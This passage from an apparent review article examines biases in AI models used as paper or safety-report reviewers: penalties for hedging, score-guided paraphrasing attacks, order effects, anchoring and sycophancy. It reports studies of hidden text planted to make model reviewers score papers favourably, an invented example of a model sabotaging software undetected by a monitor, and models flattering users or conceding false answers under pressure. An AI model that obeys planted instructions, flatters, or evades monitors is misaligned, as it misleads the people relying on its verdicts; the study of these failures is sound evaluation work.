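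With Sonnet 4.6, about 106 papers passed only in their confident version and 14 only in their cautious one. Some of these changes are noise, because Sonnet also changed its decision on 16% of papers when the versions differed only in proficiency. But those changes went in both directions about equally, whereas switching from cautious to confident wording mostly turned fails into passes. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed a decision, but only because they rated nearly every paper far above the pass mark.

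Macharla Vasu and colleagues instead emphasise how often the confident version got the higher rating. It did so between 1.3 times (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 7.0 times (Sonnet 4.6) as often as the cautious version. This ratio depends on how much a reviewer's ratings vary by chance as well as on the size of the effect. Gemini's average gap of 0.22 points was larger than GPT-5.5's 0.14, but its ratio was lower, at 1.3 compared with 2.7. Gemini's repeated ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5.5, so chance decided many more of its comparisons.

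English proficiency had almost no effect on the overall rating. The averages differed by at most 0.1 points, and no model had a statistically significant preference. Four of the six models gave native-style versions higher marks for clarity, which style should affect. Because the rewrites were subtle, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also told the models to give weight to style, to check that the test could detect a bias. GPT-5.5 then gave the native-style version the higher rating 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, Sonnet 4.3 times and Gemini 2.2 times. The lack of an effect under the normal instructions is therefore fairly good news for authors who write correct English as a second language. When the researchers varied confidence and proficiency together on 126 papers, four models significantly preferred confident non-native writing to cautious native writing, and none significantly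 preferred the reverse.

Confident wording also changed the reviewers' written comments. When another model sorted the praise and criticism by topic, the confident versions had more favourable comments on their presentation, methods, theory and contribution. Reading only the comments therefore doesn't avoid the effect. All six reviewers also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, even though the experiments were the same.

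A model that agrees with experts can still favour confident writing. Sonnet had the strongest preference for confident writing of any model, yet its ratings of the original papers were closer to the human average than a typical human reviewer's were. However, that measure favours reviewers who stay near the middle of the scale.

### A penalty for hedging

The effect looks more like a penalty for caution than a reward for confidence. The original papers contained about 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6. The confident versions were close to ordinary academic prose, while the cautious ones had about nine times as many hedges as the originals. All six models rated the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident ones significantly above them.

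Comparisons with the originals are harder to interpret than comparisons between two rewrites. Gemini rated the originals 0.55 points above even the confident versions, a bigger gap than the one between the confident and cautious versions. One possible reason is that both rewrites left out every mention of an appendix, as instructed, which could make a paper seem less well supported. This omission can't explain the difference between the two rewrites.

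To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, the researchers used a rule-based program to add or remove each, then had three of the models review the edited versions. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings from all three. Sonnet rated the version with added hedges lower for 39% of papers and higher for 6%. Removing boosters significantly affected only Sonnet's ratings. Adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered ratings, perhaps because a sentence that is both hedged and boosted ("clearly may") reads badly. Clumsy insertion could also explain part of the drop in ratings after hedges were added.

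Wang and colleagues found a similar penalty when they rewrote the key claims of the 100 ICLR 2025 papers in their sample in cautious, neutral and bold language. The table shows the average change from the original on a ten-point scale.

| Wording of key claims | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

GPT 5.1 lowered its scores almost as much for bold wording as for cautious wording. The paper describes the bold versions as scoring nearly the same as the originals, which is roughly true only for Gemini 2.5. Rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop in GPT 5.1's scores, since neutral rewriting made little difference. If the bold versions claimed more than the results supported, the lower scores were justified.

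Hedges may change a paper's claims as well as its style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method on their own introduction, which describes changing a paper's style "while preserving its underlying research content". In the cautious version, this becomes "while seeking to preserve" it. This weakens the claim, because a method that seeks to preserve content may fail to. The cautious rewrites scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automatic measure of factual consistency, the lowest score among the four kinds of rewrite. Their score rose to 0.935 when the researchers ignored hedges and boosters.

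Some of the penalty may therefore be a fair response to a more modest paper. Modesty could justify a lower mark for significance, but it is a poor reason to lower the mark for evidence, because the same results support a modest claim better than a bold one. In the study by Chen and colleagues, removing a hedge could turn a supported claim into an overclaim. A reviewer checking for overclaiming should prefer the hedged version, but all six models favored the unhedged one.

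The models may have had some reason to mark down the hedged rewrites. At 13.6 per 1,000 words, the hedges are frequent, and some make the authors sound unsure of what they did. A human referee who reads that authors "attempt to assess" something could wonder whether they succeeded. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not give the rewrites to human referees, so we can't tell whether people would have marked them down less than the models did. They cite a simulated review experiment by Sayegh and colleagues (2024), which found a modest link between writing style and human recommendations.

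In real papers, style also varies with topic and quality, so correlations between wording and scores are weaker evidence. Thelwall found the word "here", as in "here we show", in 12.7% of the abstracts that GPT-OSS-120B scored above the median and 4.3% of those below it. Headings such as "objectives" and "materials" were more common in the lower half. The model may give higher scores to direct writing, or laboratory biologists and clinical researchers may just write abstracts differently.

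### Paraphrasing until the score goes up

Rewording can raise scores even when it isn't meant to make the text sound more or less confident. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) reworded only the abstracts of papers that five AI conferences had not accepted. A plain paraphrase raised the average score from 4.2 to 4.6 on ICLR's scale. Some of that rise may have happened without the rewording, because he had selected papers with low model scores, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second review.

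He then used the reviewer's scores to guide the paraphrasing. Over 32 rounds, a model wrote several versions of an abstract, was given their scores, and tried again. The best versions raised the ICLR average to as high as 6.4.

When an author picks the best of more than 250 versions, some of the gain will be luck, because the winner probably happened to get generous reviews. A better test is to give the winning version to a different reviewer. Across the five conferences, the originals averaged 2.7 points. The winning versions averaged 4.2 to 4.5 from the reviewer that had guided the search and 3.2 to 3.8 from other models. A third to three fifths of the gain carried over to the other models, so the models must share some of the preferences that the search exploited.

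Three doctoral students compared 64 of the reworded abstracts with the originals and rated how closely the meanings matched on a scale from 0 to 2. Their average scores were 1.7 to 1.8, about the same as for plain paraphrases. The rewording mostly preserved the meaning, but not always perfectly, and a slightly stronger claim in an abstract could raise a paper's score.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that conferences should study automated review rigorously before relying on it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite the paper as further evidence that paraphrasing can shift scores substantially.

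This can happen without any intent to manipulate. A developer that has a model review drafts of a safety report, revises the wording and asks again is running a small version of Kaneko's search. The score will rise whether a revision fixes a real problem or only uses wording the model scores highly. A better score on the final draft is therefore weak evidence of a better report, especially if it comes from the model that reviewed the earlier drafts.

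An author can also plant text that tells any model reading the document to review it favourably. Li and colleagues tested such hidden text on their 898 papers and measured its effect on those that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. With Gemini 3 Flash, scores rose for about 76% of these papers, and 71% reached at least 8. With GPT-5.4, scores rose for 9.5%, and only 1.8% reached 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised few scores but made fewer negative comments on 39% of the papers. Some of the changes with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be ordinary variation between reviews. ICLR's 2026 rules treat hidden instructions to models as research misconduct.

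### When authors state their own limitations

A hedge, such as "the model may be safe", weakens a claim, while a stated limitation, such as "we tested the model only in English", gives the reader new information. Stating a limitation could lower a paper's score, or it could draw the reviewer's attention away from a worse problem.

Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, examined whether authors can steer a model's review through the limitations they admit. They compared reviews by GPT-4o and by people with the limitations stated in 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. As noted earlier, the model repeated those limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviewers did. Three open models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, also repeated them more than people did. Ye and colleagues warn that an author could admit to a missing experiment that is easy to run, finish it while the paper is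 under review, and have an answer ready when the model's review mentions it.

A good review should mention a paper's most serious weaknesses even if the authors have already listed them, so repeating a limitation isn't necessarily a fault. Human referees may leave these weaknesses out because the authors have covered them. If so, the ratio of 4.5 exaggerates how much less independent the model is. A stronger test would be to delete the list and check whether the model still finds those weaknesses, and whether it uses the space in its review for others. The models in this study are also two years old.

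Ye and colleagues did not measure the score in this experiment, so their results don't show whether candour lowers it. The results on hedging suggest that it does, as does the correlation in *LLM-REVal* between critical language and lower scores for human-written papers. But Ebadian and colleagues describe a case in which a model preferred a flawed experiment because its description disclosed the flaw.

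Even a reviewer with no bias against candour will penalise it if it misses some hidden flaws. Suppose a report has a flaw that costs $d$ points whenever the reviewer knows about it, and the reviewer finds an undisclosed flaw with probability $r$. Disclosing the flaw costs $d$ points, while hiding it costs $rd$ points on average. The price of disclosure is the difference:

$$d - rd = (1-r)d$$

Suppose a flaw lowers the score by 1 point. If the reviewer would find 70% of such flaws anyway, disclosing it lowers the score by 0.3 points on average. If the reviewer has no chance of finding it, disclosure lowers the score by the full point. Disclosure therefore lowers the score most for facts that no reviewer can find in a safety report's text, such as how many tests the developer ran and left out.

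Giving credit for disclosure would offset this, but it could also let a bad test pass. It is better to judge separately whether a report is open about its weaknesses and whether the remaining evidence supports its conclusion.

Repetition would also matter more for safety reports, because they have few other reviewers to point out what the developer left off its list. Readers may take a repeated criticism as independent confirmation that the developer has named the main problem. These studies all used research papers, so we can't tell from them how large either effect would be for a safety report.

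### The wording of the request

The effect of a request is easiest to see in an example. The following paragraph from a safety report is invented, and the responses to it are an illustration, not a result:

> We gave the model 40 opportunities to sabotage a software project without our monitor noticing. It succeeded 3 times. We have since improved the monitor. We conclude that undetected sabotage is unlikely, although the model may have realised that this was a test.

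A neutral request, such as "Does the evidence support the conclusion?", prompts the reviewer to compare the two. Three successes in 40 attempts is 7.5%, and with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as 20%. Even at 7.5%, a model that made 20 independent attempts would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once, so "unlikely" might be a fair description of one attempt but not of months of use.

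A critical request, such as "find the flaws", encourages a reviewing model to list problems: the developer didn't report a new test of the improved monitor, the sample was small, and the tested model might have behaved differently because it recognised the test. These points are useful, but the reviewer would probably produce a list for a sound paragraph too, because the wording implies that there are flaws. The reviewer also isn't asked which flaws, if any, undermine the conclusion.

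A reassuring request might be, "Is this a fair summary of our results?" The reviewer could correctly answer yes, because the paragraph reports all three successes and includes a caveat. A reader might take that answer as support for the conclusion, which the reviewer hadn't assessed.

All three answers could be correct because the requests ask different questions, so getting different answers isn't evidence of bias. To measure a framing effect, a researcher has to keep the question fixed and change only its slant, for example by asking in one version whether the evidence supports the conclusion and in another whether it fails to support it.

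Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried several neutral requests on 126 of their papers, with Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. In their standard request, they told the model not to give vague sections the benefit of the doubt and described each review criterion and each point on the rating scale. Progressively shorter requests left out more of these instructions. The preference for confident writing remained strong under every neutral request they tested it with, and they conclude that reviewers are insensitive to how the task is worded.

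That conclusion holds for the difference between two versions of a paper, but not for the scores themselves. In the comparison of native and non-native versions, Sonnet's average rating rose from 4.3 with the full request to 4.7 with the shortest one. This rise is as large as the effect of confident wording on Sonnet's ratings, and it moves the average above the pass mark of 4.5. Like the offset in lenient scores, it matters most when a single safety report has to meet a fixed standard.

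The effect was larger for other models. When the researchers told the reviewers to give weight to style, Gemini 3.5 Flash's average rating for the native-style versions rose from 4.8 to 6.5. That request also left out the detailed criteria and the description of the scale, so it isn't clear which change raised the ratings.

Users can also tell the reviewer which side to take. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, had ChatGPT score the titles and abstracts of 1,490 sociology articles from eight pairs of rival paradigms, or schools of thought. One pair set Marxist sociology against the tradition of Pierre Bourdieu, which gives culture a more independent role. Every run used the same scoring rules, taken from the UK's national research assessment. ChatGPT scored each article with no stated allegiance, as a follower of the article's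 own paradigm, and as a follower of the rival one. In other runs, they also told it to oppose the paradigm it didn't follow.

ChatGPT scored articles highest when it followed their paradigm and lowest when it followed the rival one and was told to oppose theirs. Sympathetic instructions raised scores only slightly compared with the neutral request, but instructions to oppose a paradigm lowered some articles' scores a lot. One explanation is that ChatGPT already reviews generously when the request is neutral, which leaves little room for scores to rise. If so, making a reassuring request neutral might not make a review much stricter.

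The test was designed to favour finding an effect. ChatGPT proposed the pairs of paradigms and wrote the searches that selected the articles, so that the paradigms would match its existing knowledge. Some of the pairs may not be real rivals, though Thelwall and colleagues ran a second study on five more tightly defined pairs. Their results show that instructions can make a model partisan, but not that an ordinary request does so by accident. A request written from a developer's point of view, for example one that describes the developer's approach to risk as correct, could unintentionally have a similar effect on a review of its safety report.

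Background material can also change a reviewer's scores. Wang and colleagues gave their two models summaries of related research that described the field as either flourishing or stagnant. The flourishing version raised Gemini 2.5's scores by 0.16 points, and the stagnant version lowered GPT 5.1's by 0.31 points. Neither version had a clear effect on the other model. A developer that supplies its reviewer with summaries of earlier safety work could therefore influence the verdict without changing the report or the instructions.

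## Do order and earlier scores change the verdict?

A model's verdict on a document can also depend on what else it has read in the same conversation, and in what order. An *order effect* is a change in verdict caused by the position of a document, option or criterion. *Anchoring* is the influence of an earlier score or review on a new one that should be independent. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, if a model gives one report a 4 out of 10 and then gives a second report a low score in the same conversation, the second score may be low because the report came second, or because the 4 is still in the conversation. Swapping the reports changes both the order and the earlier score. To separate the two effects, a researcher can keep the order fixed and change the earlier score, or leave out the scores and change the order.

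Most experiments on these effects have used short texts, such as chat answers and summaries. Some have used research papers, but not safety reports.

### Which document comes first

When a model compares two documents, it may favour whichever one is in a particular position. Researchers call this position bias, and a small addition to a standard ranking model describes it:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{first wins}) = q_1 - q_2 + \gamma$$

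Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the qualities of the first and second documents, and $\gamma$ is the advantage of being shown first. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 1 means 73%. Without $\gamma$, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise wins and losses into a ranking. The version with $\gamma$ dates from the 1970s, and *DIAL* (2026) builds on it to correct position bias.

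Suppose the better document leads by 0.4 and $\gamma$ is 0.6. When the better document comes first, its logit is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and it wins 73% of the time. When it comes second, its logit is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and it wins 45% of the time. The average is 59%, close to the 60% expected from an unbiased model. Averaging works less well when the bias is strong. If $\gamma$ is 3, the better document wins 97% of the time when first and 7% when second, and the average of 52% barely separates the two documents.

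Position matters most when the documents are close in quality. With a gap of 2 instead of 0.4, and $\gamma$ still at 0.6, the better document wins 93% of the time when it comes first and 80% when it comes second. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that studies from 2023 and 2024 found the same pattern in chat answers, and that the size of the bias depended on the task.

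Tests of models from that period gave very different results. In *LCES* (2025), a study of essay scoring, the small model Mistral-7B changed 51.4% of its verdicts on one set of essays when the essays' order was reversed, while GPT-4o changed fewer. A model that always chose the first essay would change every verdict, and one that chose at random would change half, so this figure alone can't separate position bias from noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first of two answers on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 17. The paper treats this difference as important, but a gap of four questions could easily be due to chance.

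*MEDit-Bench* (2026) separates position from noise more clearly, although it compares edited videos, not documents. Human edits beat AI edits 55.6% of the time when the human edit came first and 20.2% when it came second. When Gemini 3 Pro judged the same pairs again in the same order, 83% to 87% of its verdicts agreed. Putting the two win rates into the logit model gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.8 and an average quality gap of about 0.6 in favour of the AI edits. Being shown first therefore affected the verdicts more than the average quality gap did, and repeating the comparison in the same order would not have revealed this effect.

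Other recent models show less bias. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) had models compare texts with and without what looked like citations. Changing the order changed GPT-5.5's rate of preference for the cited text by only 2.7 percentage points in one part of the test. Order affected DeepSeek and Claude models more, but they called every pair of identical plain texts a tie in both orders. The study concludes that position bias appeared only once one of the texts had citations. But models can easily recognize identical texts, and a model that calls a tie doesn't make the choice that would show a bias. Two different texts of similar quality would be a harder test.

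Position bias also matters when researchers use pairwise comparisons to rank papers. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to compare pairs of conference papers and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn its choices into a ranking. Unless the Bradley–Terry model includes a term for presentation order, any advantage a paper gets from being shown first raises its estimated quality.

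The bias can affect a ranking because some papers come first more often than others. If the order is random and each paper takes part in ten comparisons, about one paper in six will come first at least seven times. With a $\gamma$ of 0.6, coming first seven times out of ten adds about 0.24 to a paper's position on the quality scale, more than half the gap between the two documents in the example above. Some researchers therefore run every comparison in both orders. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which asked models which of two papers had more citations, counted an answer as correct only if it was right in both orders.

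### Batches of papers and lists of criteria

A model that scores several papers in one request can also favour the earlier ones. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini score 232 ICLR submissions in groups of five, using only titles and abstracts in the main version. Papers further down the list tended to get lower scores, even when the order was random. The correlation between position and score averaged −0.28 over seven runs. If scores fall steadily down the list, this correlation implies that the first paper scores about 0.8 standard deviations above the fifth on average.

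By comparison, the model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.28 to 0.34 in the three runs with random groups of abstracts. A paper's place in the list therefore predicted the model's score almost as well as human reviewers' scores did. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one might do better.

The other papers in the group can also affect a paper's score. In an earlier version of the experiment, Huang and Zhou accidentally grouped papers of nearly equal quality. The model gave one paper a 7 out of 10 when it was grouped with four similarly weak papers, though all three human reviewers had given it a 1. In three runs with random groups, the model gave it 5, 4 and 5. This is one example, and comparison with better papers brought the score closer to the human one. But if the aim is to judge a report against a fixed standard, its score shouldn't depend on which other reports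 the model is reading.

Ranking papers with Elo, the chess rating method, can add another order effect because Elo updates the scores after every comparison. If two papers start level and each beats the other once, the winner of the second comparison finishes about 3 points ahead under the settings Huang and Zhou used. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once avoids this.

Asking for a ranked list doesn't remove position bias. In tests on chat answers in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), models showed the most position bias when they ranked several answers directly and the least when they compared the answers in pairs before ranking them.

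Order can matter even when there is only one document, because the request often includes a *rubric*, a list of criteria or of descriptions for each score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on stories, news summaries and chat answers. They listed the descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5 in ten orders, with each score appearing equally often in each place, so a model with no position bias would choose each place 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place, choosing it 27.8% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

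Xu and colleagues then had the models score several criteria in one answer and varied the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended on its place in the list. The gap between its scores in the best and worst places averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the texts. The largest gap was 0.80 points.

A bias that is small on average can still change which text ranks first. When Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate texts, averaging over ten orders of the score descriptions instead of using one fixed order changed the top choice for 15% to 41% of prompts. For GPT-OSS-120B, which showed hardly any bias on average, the range was 21% to 38%. As with Popov's filenames, an effect that nearly cancels out across documents can be large for one of them. The texts were much shorter than a paper or a safety report, so the effect may differ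 in size when a model checks a long report against a list of criteria.

### The order of a long text

Moving the sections of a long document might also change the verdict. The closest evidence comes from Preiss and Yang (2026). *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* varied where the instructions appeared in the prompt but left the paper under review unchanged. The study used 98 health research outputs that specialists had scored from 1 to 4 for a UK university's internal assessment. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-10B, reviewed them with the scoring rules, the paper and the output format in three orders.

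The order made little difference to accuracy in any of the settings tested. The share of scores that matched the specialists' varied by 2.4 percentage points for Llama and 3.5 for Falcon. A direct test of whether order changes the verdict could, for example, move a paper's limitations from the end to the beginning without changing the wording. The result would matter for safety reports, because the developer decides whether a failed test appears in the summary or on page 150.

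The order mattered more when the rules included a proposed score. When Preiss and Yang supplied the specialists' score, Llama's accuracy rose by 4.5 and 6.6 percentage points in the two orders that put the rules before the paper, and by 18 points when the rules came after it. Falcon's accuracy rose by 15 to 16 points in all three orders. For some models, the effect of an earlier score may depend on where it appears.

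### How strongly an earlier score pulls

Psychologists discovered anchoring in people long before anyone tested it in language models. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the UN. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The 55-point difference in the anchor moved the estimates by 20 points, a pull of about 0.36, where 0 means ignoring the anchor and 1 means copying it.

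Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran a similar test on eight models. The models scored 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts included summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. In one version, the model received only the task, the text and the criteria. Another version also included a note that the text was a revision, the attempt number, and the previous attempt's score, which was a random number below 4. The table shows the change in the average score and in the share of texts that passed.

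| Model | Change in score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The scores fell for every model, but the drop for Llama 3.1 8B could be due to chance. So could the rises in the pass rates of the last two models. The effect was much weaker on code reviews (−0.05 points on average) than on the other kinds of text (−0.28 to −0.34). All eight models are now old, and the experiment, like Popov's first study, used only a small number of texts. If we treat the 20 texts as a sample from a wider range, Claude's average drop could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.14 points.

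The earlier score may not account for all of these drops, because the request also mentioned a revision and an attempt number. Two follow-up tests with GPT-4.1 suggest that the value of the earlier score matters in some cases and not in others. On one piece of creative writing, the score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have treated any earlier failure as a bad sign. On one summary, the average score fell from 4.2 to 3.8, and each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27 points.

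Every earlier score in the experiment was a fail, so the results don't show whether a high earlier score would raise a weak text's score. That question is probably more important for safety reports, since a developer is more likely to publish a report after a favourable internal review than after a bad one.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested categories instead of scores, using 441 samples from a system that checks whether companies' messages follow the rules. People had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited. On 222 samples that an older model had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it saw it. For the rest, the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 (about 10%). A model that sees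 the conclusion of an earlier check may miss errors it would otherwise catch.

There is less evidence on research papers. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer combines several reviews into one recommendation. Across 50 papers, the first review had a weight of 0.255 in GPT-4o's recommendations and 0.193 in those of human committees. The study calls this anchoring, but it could equally be an order effect, and the difference may be noise given the small sample. Shuffling the reviews and then changing only the score in the first one would separate these explanations.

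Including earlier scores in a prompt doesn't always move a model's score toward them. In one of Huang and Zhou's tests, GPT-4o-mini saw three similar papers with their human scores before scoring a new one. The example papers came from a set that averaged 5.1 out of 10, but the model's scores averaged 7.7, slightly higher than the 7.3 they averaged without examples. An earlier score may have more influence when it belongs to the document under review, but this is only a guess because the experiments used different models and texts.

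### Using an earlier review or copying it

A model can be right to change its verdict after reading an earlier review. If the earlier reviewer noted that the totals in a table don't add up, a good reviewer will check the table and lower the score if the criticism is right. Even a score without comments gives some information if the person who gave it was competent. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't tell the models that the earlier scores were random, so some adjustment was reasonable.

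Readers who take agreement as a sign of reliability will be too confident if they treat the second review as independent. Suppose two reviewers' independent scores would have equally large random errors, but the second reviewer moves 30% of the way towards the first one's score. The error variance of their average rises by only 9%, so the combined verdict is almost as accurate as before. But the gap between the two scores shrinks by 30%, so the reviewers seem to agree more closely than they really do.

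Copying an earlier score is easy to mistake for good judgement if that score is right. In Preiss and Yang's main comparison, the share of Llama-3.1-405B's scores that matched the specialists' rose from 64% to 84% when the request included the specialists' score. A model that copied the supplied score without reading the paper would have reached 100%.

A *random-score test* tells the two apart. The researcher has the model score a document several times with no earlier score, then several times with earlier scores chosen at random, both high and low. Suppose the model would give the document a 5 on its own. If it reviews independently, it will still give about a 5 after seeing a 2 or an 8. If it copies, it will give the 2 or the 8, and if it has a pull of 0.3, it will give 4.1 or 5.9. The scores made with no earlier score are needed because a model might lower its verdict by the same amount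 after any earlier score, as GPT-4.1 did on the creative writing. A matching request with an irrelevant number in place of the score would show whether the model was responding to the score or just to the extra text.

Preiss and Yang ran part of this test by supplying every score from 1 to 4 for each paper. They told the models that the score came from a specialised model and that they should change it only on substantial evidence, so the test measures how models follow that instruction as much as it measures unprompted anchoring. In the main setting, with Llama-3.1-8B, the final score matched the supplied one 32% of the time and had a correlation of 0.32 with it. Preiss and Yang conclude that the model was not simply copying. The 32% match rate supports this more strongly than it may appear, because a model that ignored the supplied score would still match it 25% of the time, once for every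 four scores supplied. In other settings, the match rate was as high as 48%.

Preiss and Yang used another model to rate, from 0 to 1, how well each written review covered the specialists' points. Coverage of the specialists' criticisms averaged 0.24 when the supplied score corrected a verdict that had been too high, and 0.20 when the verdict stayed too high. The model often reached the right score without finding the specialists' reasons for it. Its wording still changed to suit the new score, with less praise for novelty, so a reader could mistake the review for independent support for a number the model had been given.

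Tests that supply only an earlier score don't show how a model handles a review that gives reasons. To test this, a researcher could plant an error in a paper and give the model either a review that identifies the error or one that describes an error that isn't there. A model that checks the criticism should lower its score only after the accurate review, while a model that copies will lower it after either. Developers could run the same test on drafts of a safety report, since a model reviewing a system card has reproduced an earlier review.

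## Does the model give way to authors and to the person asking?

*Sycophancy* in a review means shifting the verdict towards what the author or the person asking seems to want. A model might praise a text more when the user seems to have written it. If the user hints at a verdict, for example by calling a report solid, the model might agree with it. It might also withdraw a correct criticism when an author or user objects.

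Anchoring differs from sycophancy because a model can move towards an earlier score even when nothing indicates who gave it. Leniency doesn't depend on social cues either, since a lenient model overrates weak work whoever is asking. Someone who uploads their own draft and gets a glowing review can't tell from that review whether the model was lenient or sycophantic. If the draft gets the same praise in a new conversation, with no sign that the user wrote it, the praise is leniency.

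Most of the evidence on sycophancy comes from chat and question answering. The experiments on authors' replies used research papers, and none used safety reports.

### Praise for the user's own work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five chat models, including Claude 2 and GPT-4, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated the requests with an added sentence in which the user claimed to have written the text, denied having written it, or said they really liked or disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the originals. The comments often became more positive when the user said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

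The experiment measured how often the comments changed, not by how much, and the models gave no scores. Sharma, Tong and colleagues also suggested a cause for the changes. They analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset that records which of two responses people preferred, which is the kind of data developers use to train models. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of people's choices, although people also favoured truthful responses. Training on these choices therefore rewards some flattery.

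Developers report that their newer models are less sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's results, in which the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Anthropic reports a marked improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. These are the companies' own measurements of general behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how much a current model flatters an author who asks for a review.

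*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that excessive praise depends heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions. On moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models mostly praised the user's answer rather than the user. Such praise would be hard to spot in a review, where readers expect an assessment of the work.

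A safety report contains both kinds of question. A reviewer can check whether 3 successes out of 40 is 7.5%, but has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is more like the moral questions. If the pattern carries over, flattery would affect the reviewer's judgement of the risk more than its check of the arithmetic.

### Agreement with the verdict the user suggests

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models agree with users to please them. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to four current models from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. The models often followed the claim when it came from the user, less often when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from a source that seemed credible, such as an expert.

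In another version, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that the models weren't mainly trying to please a reader. They may have treated the user's opinion as evidence and given it too much weight. If so, sycophancy and anchoring work more similarly than their definitions suggest, and telling the model that the developer won't see the review may not help much if the request still contains the developer's opinion.

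Models also give way more often when the user's claim is harder to check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models a question and then pushed an answer or opinion on them in three further messages. With extended reasoning switched off, the models ended up endorsing a false answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, 6.4% of those about logic puzzles in which a single clue ruled out the user's answer, and 29.7% of those about puzzles in which the model had to combine at least four clues. On personal choices, which have no correct answer, they endorsed the user's preference 77.0% of the time.

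Yang and colleagues distinguish between giving up a known answer and deferring on a question the model can't solve. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they couldn't. With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all of the puzzles and never gave in.

The kind of pressure hardly mattered. Plain repetition worked slightly better than emotional appeals or bad arguments, and 84% of the concessions present at the end had first appeared after the first push. In a review, one mild remark from the user could therefore cause most of the concessions that repeated pressure would.

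Extra reasoning should help a model defend a criticism it can check, such as that a table contains an error, but not one that depends on tests the report leaves out. On contested policies, where there is no checkable answer, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%.

### Replies from authors

Many conferences let authors reply to reviews, and referees can then change their scores. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review their 100 ICLR papers, then sent each model a confident reply that rejected its criticisms but offered no new evidence. Scores rose by 0.42 points for Gemini and 0.65 for GPT on a ten-point scale, and no score fell. The paper gives the share of scores that rose as 81% in one place and 89% in another.

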